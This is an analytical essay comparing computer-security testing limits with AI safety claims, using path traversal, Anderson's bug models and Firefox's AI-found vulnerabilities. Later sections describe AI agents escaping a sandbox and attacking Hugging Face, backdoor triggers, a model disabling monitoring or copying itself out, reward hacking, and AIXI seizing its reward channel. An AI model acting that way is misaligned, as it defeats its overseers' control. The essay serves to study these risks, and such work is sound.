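# Attacker–defender asymmetry in computer security as a precedent for AI safety claims

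## Why one attack proves insecurity and no test proves security

Computer security means keeping computer systems within their owners' rules while other people try to make the systems break them. One successful attack proves a system insecure, but a thousand failed attacks show only that those thousand fail. For fifty years engineers have looked for ways to live with this asymmetry, including hired attackers, official certificates, rewards for reported flaws, mathematical proof and layers of defence. Developers of artificial intelligence face a related problem whenever they make a safety claim, which is a statement that an AI system will not, or cannot, cause a specified kind of harm under specified conditions. How far security's experience can guide them depends on why the asymmetry exists, which is as much a matter of logic as of engineering.

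### A flaw, an attack and a failed repair

A program of a few lines in *CWE-22*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, illustrates the basic terms. A social network stores each member's profile as a file in the directory `/users/cwe/profiles`. When a visitor supplies a user name, the program adds it to the end of the directory's path and opens the file at that location. For `alice`, it opens `/users/cwe/profiles/alice`, as the programmer intended. But two dots in a file path mean "the directory above", and the program does not check for them. If a visitor enters `../../../etc/passwd`, the program goes up three levels to the top of the file system and opens `/etc/passwd`, the machine's password file.

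The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its rules forbid. The string of dots and slashes is an exploit, a working input or program that uses a vulnerability and so proves that it exists. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and until the maker issues one, the vulnerability is a zero-day. A flaw can only be a vulnerability if the system has rules. InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability* quotes a definition from RFC 4949, a glossary for internet engineers, that refers to a weakness someone could use to violate the system's security policy.

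A claim of security also needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker can know, access and spend. For the profile program, it might be "anyone on the internet, able to send any user name, with no account on the machine". That threat model does not cover someone who steals the disk, which checking user names would not prevent.

Repairing the program is harder than it looks. MITRE describes a patch for a similar program that deletes only the first `../` from the input. The patched program passes a test with `../secret` because it looks for a harmless file called `secret`, but an attacker can still escape the directory by entering `../../secret`. Deleting every `../` in a single pass also fails, because `.../...//` contains the sequence twice and removing both copies leaves `../`.

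Professionals make the same mistake. In Openwall's *Apache httpd 2.4.50 post mortem* (2021), the developers of the Apache web server describe how they patched one flaw twice. A web address can use a code in place of any character, such as `%2e` for a dot. Version 2.4.49 of the server missed some dots written this way, which let attackers read files outside the permitted directories. The developers released version 2.4.50 a week after they learned of the flaw, and the team that had reported it checked the patch. The patch stopped the reported exploit but not `%%32%65`, which the server decoded once into `%2e` and again into a dot, and which let an attacker run commands on the machine. Outsiders reading the new code soon noticed, and the developers released version 2.4.51 two days after their report. Both exploits worked only where administrators had removed a default rule that denies access,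 but attackers did use the original flaw against real servers, according to its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2021-41773*. The developers added tests and wrote that they expected people to attack the new patch in ways they could not think of themselves.

### A requirement that something never happen

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder attributed this difficulty to the "negative quality of the requirement to prevent all unauthorized actions" (reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 university security course, *CSE 127*). A negative property holds only if something never happens. To check the positive requirement that the program display Alice's profile, a tester requests the profile and sees whether it appears. To check that no visitor can read another file, the tester would have to show that nothing a visitor might send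 would expose one.

Their evidence came from penetration tests, which are authorised attempts, limited in time and scope, to break into a system. Testers had tried many general-purpose systems, and in every case users could write programs that reached information they had no right to. Even designers who had made security an important aim had left flaws behind. Saltzer and Schroeder added that such flaws last because normal use does not include attempts at improper access, so years of it do not reveal them.

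In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) estimated how long it would take to rule out ordinary errors by testing. His example was a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. This led to Dijkstra's much-quoted remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Structured programming*, he concluded that a proof of correctness should therefore depend only on the text of the program.

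Security makes Dijkstra's problem worse because an attacker chooses the input. A circuit that gives the wrong answer for one pair of inputs in a quadrillion will probably never receive that pair by chance, but if a program has an equally rare bad input, an attacker will use it as soon as they work out what it is.

### Two forms of claim

"This program has an exploit" is an existence claim, meaning that at least one input makes the program break its rules. A single finite example, called a witness, proves the claim, and anyone can check the witness by running it. "This program has no exploit" is a universal claim about every input. One counterexample refutes it, but a list of inputs that cause no violation proves it only if the list is known to be complete. Because each claim is the negation of the other, a run of failed attacks that does not prove the program secure also does not refute the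 claim that it is insecure. The security researcher Cormac Herley has emphasized the latter point.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies logicians' labels for these two forms to security. A Σ1 claim (read "sigma one") has the form "there is a *w* that passes the check", and a Π1 claim ("pi one") has the form "every *w* passes the check". In both, the check is one that a computer always finishes. In security, *w* is an input together with a number of steps, and the check is to run the program on that input for that many steps and see whether it has broken a rule.

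This translation works only if a violation shows up within a finite run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines precisely which requirements have this feature. It models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. Informally, a safety property forbids some "bad thing". In the exact definition, any run that lacks the property has a point after which no continuation could restore it. The profile program's rule is a safety property because any violation happens at an identifiable moment, when the password file goes out to a stranger, and nothing the program does later can undo that. A liveness property instead requires that something good happen eventually, for instance that every request receive an answer. No finite observation can refute that, since the answer may still come. "Safety" is a narrow technical term here. A system that does nothing has every safety property,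 according to the software newsletter Computer Things.

### What a better search changes

AI systems now find vulnerabilities that experts have overlooked, but Kang and Kim prove that no method of choosing test inputs can make a failed search conclusive. In their set-up, a proposer offers candidate attacks one after another, using any computable method, from plain counting to a model trained on every exploit ever written. A verifier runs each candidate and checks whether it worked. The search ends at the first success or when a budget runs out, in which case the result is "none found".

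A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, however the proposer found it, because the verifier has run the attack. A result of "none found" does not prove that the program is secure, because for every proposer and every budget, the search returns that result on infinitely many insecure programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of them to the search would give a procedure that correctly sorts every program into secure and insecure, and no such procedure exists.

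Even an unlimited budget would not let testing prove a program secure. A search that tries all inputs will eventually find an exploit if one exists, but on a secure program it runs forever, and an observer can never tell a search that will not succeed from one that has not succeeded yet. A better proposer only changes the order in which candidates are tried. It finds more exploits for the same money, which matters a good deal in practice, but finding none still does not prove that the program is secure.

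The theorem is easy to overread, because there can be infinitely many misses among all possible programs but very few among the programs that people write. Kang and Kim also count a statement as assured only when someone has a formal derivation of it, whereas most engineering decisions rely on degrees of assurance. A search that finds no flaws can be good evidence of security without being conclusive, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the relevant cases the search covered.

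Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, is pessimistic about using AI attackers to show that code is secure. The flaws that matter tend to lie behind long chains of rare conditions. A defender's automated attacker has a fixed budget and must not damage the systems it tests, so when it finds no flaws, it often just hasn't reached them. Code that withstands this year's models may also fall to next year's. Livshits argues from the structure of large programs and does not measure how often these problems occur.

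### What undecidability leaves open

The proof relied on the fact that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into secure and insecure. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If a program known to break the rules is attached to the end of a harmless one, the combination breaks the rules if and only if the harmless part finishes. A procedure that sorted every program correctly would therefore also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

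In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) represented a computer system as a table of who holds which rights over which files, together with commands that alter the table. They proved that whether a given right could ever reach a user who should not have it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for all such systems. This does not rule out an answer for a particular system or an algorithm for a whole class of systems. They gave an algorithm for one restricted class, which they admitted was not very realistic.

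Undecidability rules out only a universal method. A programmer can still make the profile program provably safe with respect to its rule by using one of the remedies MITRE recommends. The program looks up the visitor's text in a fixed table, where 1 stands for one permitted file and 2 for another, instead of making the text part of a path. It rejects anything not in the table. Whatever a visitor sends, the program therefore opens a permitted file or none. This follows from the program's code, so we can establish it for every possible input without testing any.

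Proofs about larger programs usually rest on an invariant, a condition that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out a violation. Each of these three requirements concerns only a single state or a single step, but together they cover runs of any length. In formal verification, a computer checks such a proof against a written specification. The checker or the specification could still be wrong, and the mathematical model might not match the machine in use.

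One objection to the argument from infinity is that real computers have finite memory and so a finite number of states. A tester could in principle check them all, and Turing's theorem does not strictly apply. Kang and Kim accept this point, which is useful for small cases. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, notes that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing them all proves it correct.

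Testing every case soon becomes impractical. A modern machine that tested a billion multiplications a second would take about seven months to get through Dijkstra's 2^54 pairs. Ten more binary digits would increase that to nearly 600 years, and a single kilobyte of memory has around 10^2466 possible states. Kang and Kim care most about whether anyone knows that the list of checked cases is complete, and for a real system nobody does.

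### The same forms in claims about AI

If an AI model writes a working exploit for a particular web browser in one conversation, that proves the model can do so. The claim that it never will covers every conversation anyone might hold with it. Red-teaming, the AI counterpart of the penetration test, consists of deliberate attempts to elicit forbidden or harmful behaviour from a model. It can refute the claim that a model will never write such an exploit but can't establish it, because the number of possible conversations, though finite, is far too large to test. If a model reads text in pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible prompts of a hundred pieces.

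| | Existence claim (Σ1) | Universal claim (Π1) |
|---|---|---|
| About a program | "It has an exploit" | "It has no exploit" |
| About an AI model | "It can do X" | "It will never do X" |
| What establishes the claim | One witness | An argument that covers every case |
| What refutes the claim | An argument that covers every case | One counterexample |

The comparison between computer security and AI safety depends on a reliable test for whether a system has done X. Running an exploit is such a test. But careful readers may disagree about whether a model's reply amounts to dangerous advice, and when they do, the reply doesn't clearly prove even that the model can do X. The claim that a model never does X also needs a threat model, because the claim is much stronger if it covers someone who can retrain the model than if it covers only members of the public typing into a chat window.

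Claims that an AI system cannot get out of its enclosure are universal as well. Kang and Kim discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran agents built on an unreleased model inside an isolated sandbox that it had tested and validated. The agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A sandbox uses a monitor to block forbidden steps, so no one has to prove that the program inside is harmless. Kang and Kim argue that this still relies on a universal claim, that every way out passes through the monitor, which was false of the registry.

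Many claims about AI are about rates, so a single failure may not disprove them. For example, "The model answers harmfully to fewer than one request in 10,000" can remain true after a harmful answer. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes the corresponding distinction for ordinary systems. An average response time under one second is a property of the whole set of runs rather than of any single run, since quick runs can make up for a slow one.

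Each additional clean trial lowers the upper bound that testing can place on a model's failure rate. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So 30,000 clean trials support a failure rate under one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At 100 million requests a day, that bound would still allow up to 10,000 failures daily.

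The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the requests the model will receive. That may be roughly true for ordinary users, but attackers look for requests that make the model fail and send those, so the measured rate no longer describes their results. To account for attackers, a developer has to claim that the success rate stays below one in 10,000 for every method of attack within the threat model. This is again a universal claim, which a sample of failed attacks does not prove.

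## How much searching the attacker and the defender each need

An attacker needs one vulnerability that the defender has missed, while the defender has to remove every vulnerability an attacker might find. How much this favours the attacker depends on how many flaws there are, how hard they are to find and how many hours each side spends looking. Simple probability theory gives opposite answers about the effect of cheap AI search, depending on whether all flaws are equally hard to find.

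### Anderson's example, with the arithmetic corrected

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs. Each bug has a mean time to failure of a billion hours, which is how long random testing would take on average to find that particular bug. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours a year.

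With a million such bugs in the product, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 1 per cent chance that Paddy's bug is among them. Anderson's published figures are 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but Brian would need ten times the hours to reach them. The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion, because Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and will still almost certainly have missed the bug Paddy found.

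Anderson added that Brian would find the bug after ten years, but that Paddy would have found nine more by then. On the corrected figures, Brian finds less than 10 per cent of the bugs in ten years of testing, so he probably knows about only one of Paddy's ten.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a product has N equally hard bugs, each with a mean time to failure of M hours. The defender tests for D hours and fixes everything that turns up. Any given bug escapes with probability e^(−D/M), which leaves about N·e^(−D/M) bugs. An attacker then tests for A hours. If A is much smaller than M, the attacker finds each remaining bug with a probability of about A/M, so the expected number of finds is

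N · e^(−D/M) · A/M

For Brian and Paddy this comes to 0.99. It would be 1 if Brian did nothing, so a year of his work lowers the number of bugs Paddy can expect to find by 1 per cent. To bring the figure down to 0.1, Brian would need about 2.3 billion hours, or 230 years at his present rate. Because D is in the exponent, the bugs disappear quickly once the defender's hours exceed M, but M is a billion hours here and Brian has only 10 million.

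### Why testing large systems pays off slowly

If all bugs were equally hard to find, a product's failure rate would fall exponentially as testers found and fixed them. According to Brady, Anderson and Ball's *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, large systems improve much more slowly. After t hours of testing and fixing, their failure rate is roughly k/t, where k is a constant. Adams first measured this relationship in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The relationship matches engineers' rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

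A mixture of easy and hard bugs explains the pattern. For example, a product might have 100 bugs that each take 100 hours to find on average, 100 that take 1,000 hours, 100 that take 10,000 hours, and so on. The table shows how many bugs remain after two amounts of testing and how often they make the product fail.

| Mean time to find each bug | Left after 1,000 hours | Failures per hour | Left after 10,000 hours | Failures per hour |
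|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 37 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 hours | 90 | 0.009 | 37 | 0.0037 |
| 100,000 hours | 99 | 0.001 | 90 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 100 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0.0001 |
| All bugs | | 0.047 | | 0.0047 |

Most failures come from bugs whose mean time to failure is close to the number of hours already tested, because testing has already removed the bugs that appear much sooner, and those that take much longer rarely cause failures. Testing for ten times as long removes these bugs too, and the ones that remain cause a tenth as many failures. If the density of bugs at failure rate ε is k/ε, the total failure rate after t hours of testing is the integral of ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) over ε, which equals k/t.

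The law is an approximation that applies only when there are many bugs, and in Adams's data the even spread held only for the harder ones. It also describes failures under the inputs the tester chooses. Brady and colleagues note that important bugs often turn up quickly when a second tester takes over software that a first has made reliable. An attacker acts as a second tester, so the defender's hours of testing may help less than the formula implies.

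Under k/t, the total number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of the testing time. In the example above, each doubling of the hours turns up roughly 30 more bugs. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk reported a similar pattern in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), after testing almost 300 open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding a set number of additional bugs within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, so finding new bugs took much more computing power than rediscovering known ones.

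### If searching becomes 1,000 times cheaper

Suppose AI makes searching 1,000 times cheaper for both sides. Brian's budget now buys the equivalent of 10^10 hours and Paddy's buys 10^6. If all bugs are equally hard to find, Brian's hours are ten times M and about 45 of the million bugs survive. Although Paddy can also search 1,000 times more than before, the number of bugs he expects to find in a year falls from 0.99 to 0.045, so in most years he finds none.

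The result is the same under k/t. After Brian has searched for D hours, the failure rate is k/D, so Paddy expects to find about k·A/D bugs in A further hours. Their hours affect this number only through the ratio A/D, which is still 1 to 10,000. Brian has removed many more bugs, but Paddy can now reach the harder ones that are left.

Anderson derived this result in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) to settle an argument about open-source software. Supporters said that publishing source code helps defenders find flaws, and critics said that it helps attackers. Anderson showed that under k/t, publishing the code helps both equally, as does anything else that makes every bug easier to find by the same factor. He treated this as an ideal case and was more interested in what might give one side an advantage.

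The outcome can also depend on who gets the cheap search first. If Paddy gets it a year before Brian, he can spend 10^6 hours searching a product that has had only 10^7 hours of testing. If all bugs are equally hard to find, he finds about 990 instead of one. Under k/t, the number he can expect to find is also 1,000 times larger. If Brian gets it first and fixes the bugs he finds before Paddy catches up, he gains under both assumptions. A developer can therefore help defenders by giving them a powerful model before releasing it to the public, even if k/t holds, although the advantage shrinks once attackers have the same tool.

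### Three escapes

Anderson considered three ways out of what he called a statistical trap. One was that perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security. That would leave 10,000, and Paddy would expect to find only one in a hundred years. But with 100 volunteers, or a grey market for trading flaws, he could again expect to find one a year. In 10 million hours, Brian would still find only 1 per cent of the bugs that matter.

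A single fix may also remove many bugs at once. Anderson's example was a new compiler, which turns source code into a form the machine can run. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area, a compiler that prevents them halves the number of critical bugs Paddy finds. Brian no longer has to find those bugs one by one, but the other half remain as hard to find as before.

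The last possibility is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that defenders can find all its bugs. Suppose this core contains a thousandth of the code and a thousandth of the bugs. Only 1,000 bugs now matter. A tester who concentrates on the core encounters each of them 1,000 times as often, so M drops to a million hours. Brian's existing budget is then ten times M and leaves 0.045 bugs on average, so usually none remain. Paddy can concentrate on the core too, but there is probably nothing left for him to find. A small core helps even under k/t, because k shrinks in proportion to the range of cases under test.

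Anderson doubted that software companies would build such cores. A strict core makes applications harder to write, and a company that wants its platform to dominate the market needs the support of application developers, so it does better to ship early and fix security later.

### What happened to Firefox

In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had included fixes for 22 found by an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win decisively. Attackers used to benefit because machines missed some bugs that people could find, and an attacker could put months of expert work into finding just one. Mozilla had seen no kind of bug that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't, and every bug the model found could also have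 been found by an elite researcher. It concluded that the defects are finite and that defenders will be able to find them all.

Mozilla's conclusion depends on how much harder the last bugs are to find than the first, not just on the number of bugs being finite. Anderson's million bugs are finite too, and so are the bugs in a system that follows k/t. Mozilla's better argument is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, which limits how obscure a bug can be. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that AI-written code could weaken this limit by making programs too complex for people to understand.

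Some of the bugs had been hard to find. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one that had been in the code for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. A third bug appeared only when a web page added more than 65,535 rows to a table, and years of fuzzing had missed it. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Besides the 271, the April fixes covered 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found internally, about a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing.

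In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly. Sceptics thought the figure of 271 was inflated. One reader replied that the release notes credited Claude with only three bugs and rated only one of those as high severity. Another asked how many of the 271 an ordinary attacker could exploit.

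Mozilla has a good answer to the first complaint. The three credits were for bugs that Anthropic had reported earlier. Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally under a few catalogue numbers. In Firefox 150, three of these numbers covered 316 bugs, including the 271. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

The question of whether the bugs can be exploited is more serious. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it produces certain kinds of memory error. It assumes that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort, and generally does not build an exploit to check. A reproducible crash proves that there is a memory error, but not that anyone can use it to break into the browser. A single high-severity bug usually isn't enough, because Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox that an attacker must also escape. The 271 flaws were worth fixing, but the number of break-ins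 they would have allowed is unknown.

Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the bugs in Firefox. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Later searches should have found few if Mozilla had nearly exhausted the bugs in April. The result fits the observation by Brady and colleagues that a new tester finds bugs the last one missed.

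The totals for later releases are harder to interpret. Mozilla (2026) listed 29 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for Firefox 155, released on 1 September. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported 76 for a release at the end of the month. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported 167 for Firefox 159, released on 27 October, including 108 of high severity.

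At least part of this rise comes from a change in how Mozilla lists bugs. Four of the 29 entries for Firefox 155 were groups of internally found bugs, whereas Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) announces a separate entry for every bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in the security team's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

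A comparison with April avoids the worst of this problem, because Mozilla's total of 423 also counted bugs one by one. Firefox 159 came out two weeks after Firefox 158, and 167 fixes in two weeks is not much slower than 423 in a month. So six months of intensive searching had not come close to finding all the bugs. This is what k/t predicts, but it doesn't rule out the more hopeful view, because Mozilla's tools improved over the summer, its programmers kept adding new code, and it has not published how many hours of searching produced each total.

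Research on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how strongly the number of vulnerabilities found depends on the searcher. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University found about 300 vulnerabilities using older GPT models. The total rose to about 600 after they organised the models' work the way they believed Mythos did, and to about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known flaws. By then they were finding flaws faster than they could write them up with proposed fixes.

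Fixing has become the bottleneck at Mozilla too. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security fixes take up 27 per cent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier. Until users install a fix, it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) turned published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

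The clearest success for defenders at Firefox came from removing a whole class of bugs. Outside researchers had several times escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser so that nothing could alter them. It later found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of its AI search, all of which had failed. Anderson's compiler was also a way to remove a whole class of bugs. This approach can't be used everywhere, since Mozilla says it can't stop and rewrite decades of old code in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

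### Can AI repair flaws as well as it exploits them?

The formulas above assume that every bug the defender finds is fixed. Brady and colleagues mention a variant in which only 85 per cent of repairs succeed. If all bugs are equally hard to find and searching takes little effort, this variant leaves Brian with about 200 bugs, more than four times the 45 he would have if every repair worked. Paddy can expect to find 0.2 of them, so Brian is still well ahead.

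About 155 of those 200 bugs survive only because a repair failed, so it matters how well AI systems repair what they find. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI agents paired tasks involving the same flaw, one to write an exploit and the other to repair the software without breaking its normal functions. Programs with fixed rules scored the results from 0 to 1. To make it less likely that agents could look up or remember the answers, the tasks used five pieces of software whose flaws had no public description or fix. Some of the flaws were real vulnerabilities that the software's makers had not yet patched.

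Repair scored higher in two of the five environments and attack in the other three. The widest gap was 0.60 for attack against 0.08 for repair, and in two environments no agent scored above zero for repair. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 0.22 for repair, but Claude averaged 0.60 for attack and Gemini 0.04. On a separate set of 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, repaired more flaws than it exploited (175 against 161), but only because it was much worse at attacking.

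Heldt and colleagues also let attackers respond to repairs. In 117 rounds, the defending agent changed the code, and then the attacking agent, which could read the change, took its turn. The attacker won 115 rounds, but this overstates how often it got around a working repair, because it also won when a repair broke the software. The researchers checked only five rounds in detail. A more direct measure comes from 524 stretches of testing in which the original exploit no longer worked. A different exploit worked in 92 of them (18 per cent). Some of these tests were of unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so 18 per cent is not a general failure rate for AI repairs. The results do show that a defender who tests a repair only against the original exploit will sometimes wrongly conclude that the bug is gone, as Apache's developers did in 2021.

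### What would count as a bug in a language model

In an ordinary program, N is the number of separate mistakes. The missing check in the previous section's profile program is one mistake, although attackers can exploit it with countless inputs, and a programmer can fix it by changing one place in the code. A language model has no such place, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. To stop one harmful reply, a developer usually has to adjust many of them again.

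One could instead let N be the number of prompts that produce a forbidden reply, but even if that number is finite, it may be too large to be useful. Or one could count methods of attack, such as asking the model to play a role or translating a request into a rare language. This number is manageable but depends on how finely one divides the methods. In either case, Mozilla's argument is hard to apply to AI models, because it relied on people having designed Firefox so that they could understand its parts.

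The k/t law can be tested even if people disagree about N. A developer could measure how many new failures each hour of red-teaming finds, retrain the model to remove them, and see how the rate changes. If the rate fell as k/t, making the search easier for both sides would leave attackers about as successful as before. But Anderson's derivation assumes that repairs do not bring back old bugs. Retraining a model to fix one failure can change unrelated replies, so the rate might fall more slowly than k/t, or even rise.

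Retraining can also remove many related failures at once, much like fixing a class of bugs, but it is harder to confirm that the whole class is gone. Developers can tell from Firefox's code that no input can alter its prototypes once they are frozen. After retraining a model, their only evidence is usually a list of prompts that no longer cause failures.

Developers can get closer to the Firefox case by changing the software around the model. If a model can act only through a small program that has no command for sending e-mail, no prompt will make the model send any, as long as the program has no flaw and the model has no way around it. This program is Anderson's small core, and engineers can search it thoroughly because it is ordinary code. It can limit what a model does to other systems, but it is much less help with a claim that the model will never explain how to make a weapon, since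 the program would have to tell a dangerous explanation from a harmless one.

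## Who or what plays the attacker in an AI safety claim

Anderson's calculation depended on an attacker, Paddy, who spends 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs because he wants to break in. With an AI system, it is less obvious who is looking. It could be a user who wants help with a crime, or the model itself, if a rule keeps it from reaching its goal. Training can also uncover loopholes, although it has no goal of its own. Sometimes nobody is looking, and the system receives an input that it handles badly. A clean test record is much stronger evidence of safety in some of these cases than in others.

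### Chance, misuse, the model itself and training

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with an example. Alice sends Bob a message along with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise on the line changes the message, the checksum Bob calculates almost certainly won't match the one he received, so he knows something went wrong. If an attacker, Eve, changes the message on purpose, she calculates a new checksum to match, and Bob notices nothing. To stop her, Alice has to calculate the checksum with a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

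Noise causes failures by chance, with nothing searching for them. Tests that find no failures can therefore put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. A single failure refutes a claim that the model never fails, but not a claim about how often it fails.

Misuse is the closest match to Paddy. People deliberately search for ways to get something the model should refuse to give them. How much searching they do depends on their number, time and tools. Once one person publishes a method, others can copy it, so a request that would come up by chance once in a billion conversations may come up thousands of times a day. One success refutes the claim that nobody covered by the threat model can get the harmful answer. A method that works reliably soon refutes claims about failure rates too, provided attackers use it.

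A model can also search for weaknesses itself. It may have a goal that its developer never intended, or it may pursue an assigned task by forbidden means. Its search gets stronger as models improve, and also depends on how many copies are running and how long they have. The model also starts inside the system. If it behaves badly only when its input contains a certain password, testers who don't know the password will almost never type it, but the model may already know it. A single failure is decisive if it lets the model disable its monitoring or copy itself to a machine outside the developer's control, because the developer may have no chance to repair anything afterwards. After a smaller failure, the developer can still correct the model or shut it down.

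In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a loophole scores better than honest work, the model becomes more likely to use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this reward hacking and treats it as a kind of accident that comes from giving a system the wrong objective. Suppose a model starts out using a loophole in one attempt in a million, a rate that would stay the same if training didn't reward the loophole. If each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.1, the model will use the loophole half the time after about 145 rounds.

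The strength of this search depends on the number of attempts and on how much better the loophole scores. A loophole does no damage if no attempt reaches it or if using it gains nothing. One use of a loophole therefore proves little about the finished model. But if that use scores better than the intended behaviour, it refutes the claim the developer needs, which is that no loophole within the model's reach does so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that flaws in a helper model are more likely to cause trouble when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then favours behaviour that the helper wrongly rates highly.

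Lin and colleagues divide the field by intent, with accidents under safety and deliberate attacks under security. They group misaligned objectives with software bugs, which is fair as a description of intent because nobody means a scoring rule to have a loophole. For judging test results, though, it matters more whether anything selects for failures, and training can do that without intent.

### The argument for a security mindset

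Several writers argue that AI developers need to think as security professionals do. Their argument begins with a claim about skill from Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008), that good engineers think about how to make things work while security people think about how to make them fail. Schneier once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote down. He thought designers miss such things because they are busy getting the product to work.

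Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One reader answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building, while security people study failures that someone causes deliberately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, removed the person from this definition. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes the difficulty to optimisation, meaning any process that selects for particular outcomes. Its example is a program that misbehaves on only one input in 10^2,300. Given a billion random inputs a second, the program would run without trouble until long after the end of the universe, but someone who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon.

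An AI system optimises even when nobody is attacking it. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward through an input channel. Hutter imagined that people would control the channel and so teach the system to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel. This would happen without a bug or an intruder, because AIXI picks the highest-scoring action available, which is not the one its programmers had in mind.

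Blocking known failures one at a time works badly against a search for new ones. A security tester who writes as elspood describes a typical case in *Security Mindset*. Every year elspood tested the same organisation's website and got it to run code typed into a form. The organisation responded each time with more complicated filters for the attacks in the last report, and the next variation got through. The proper fix was to change how the site displayed visitors' text, so that browsers would never treat it as code.

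Yudkowsky illustrates this point with a file of passwords. A programmer might encrypt the file, hide the key elsewhere on the disk, and then encrypt that key too. But an attacker who can read one part of the disk can probably read the others. It is better to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a password against but can't feasibly turn back into the password. The system's security then no longer depends on assuming that nobody can read the file.
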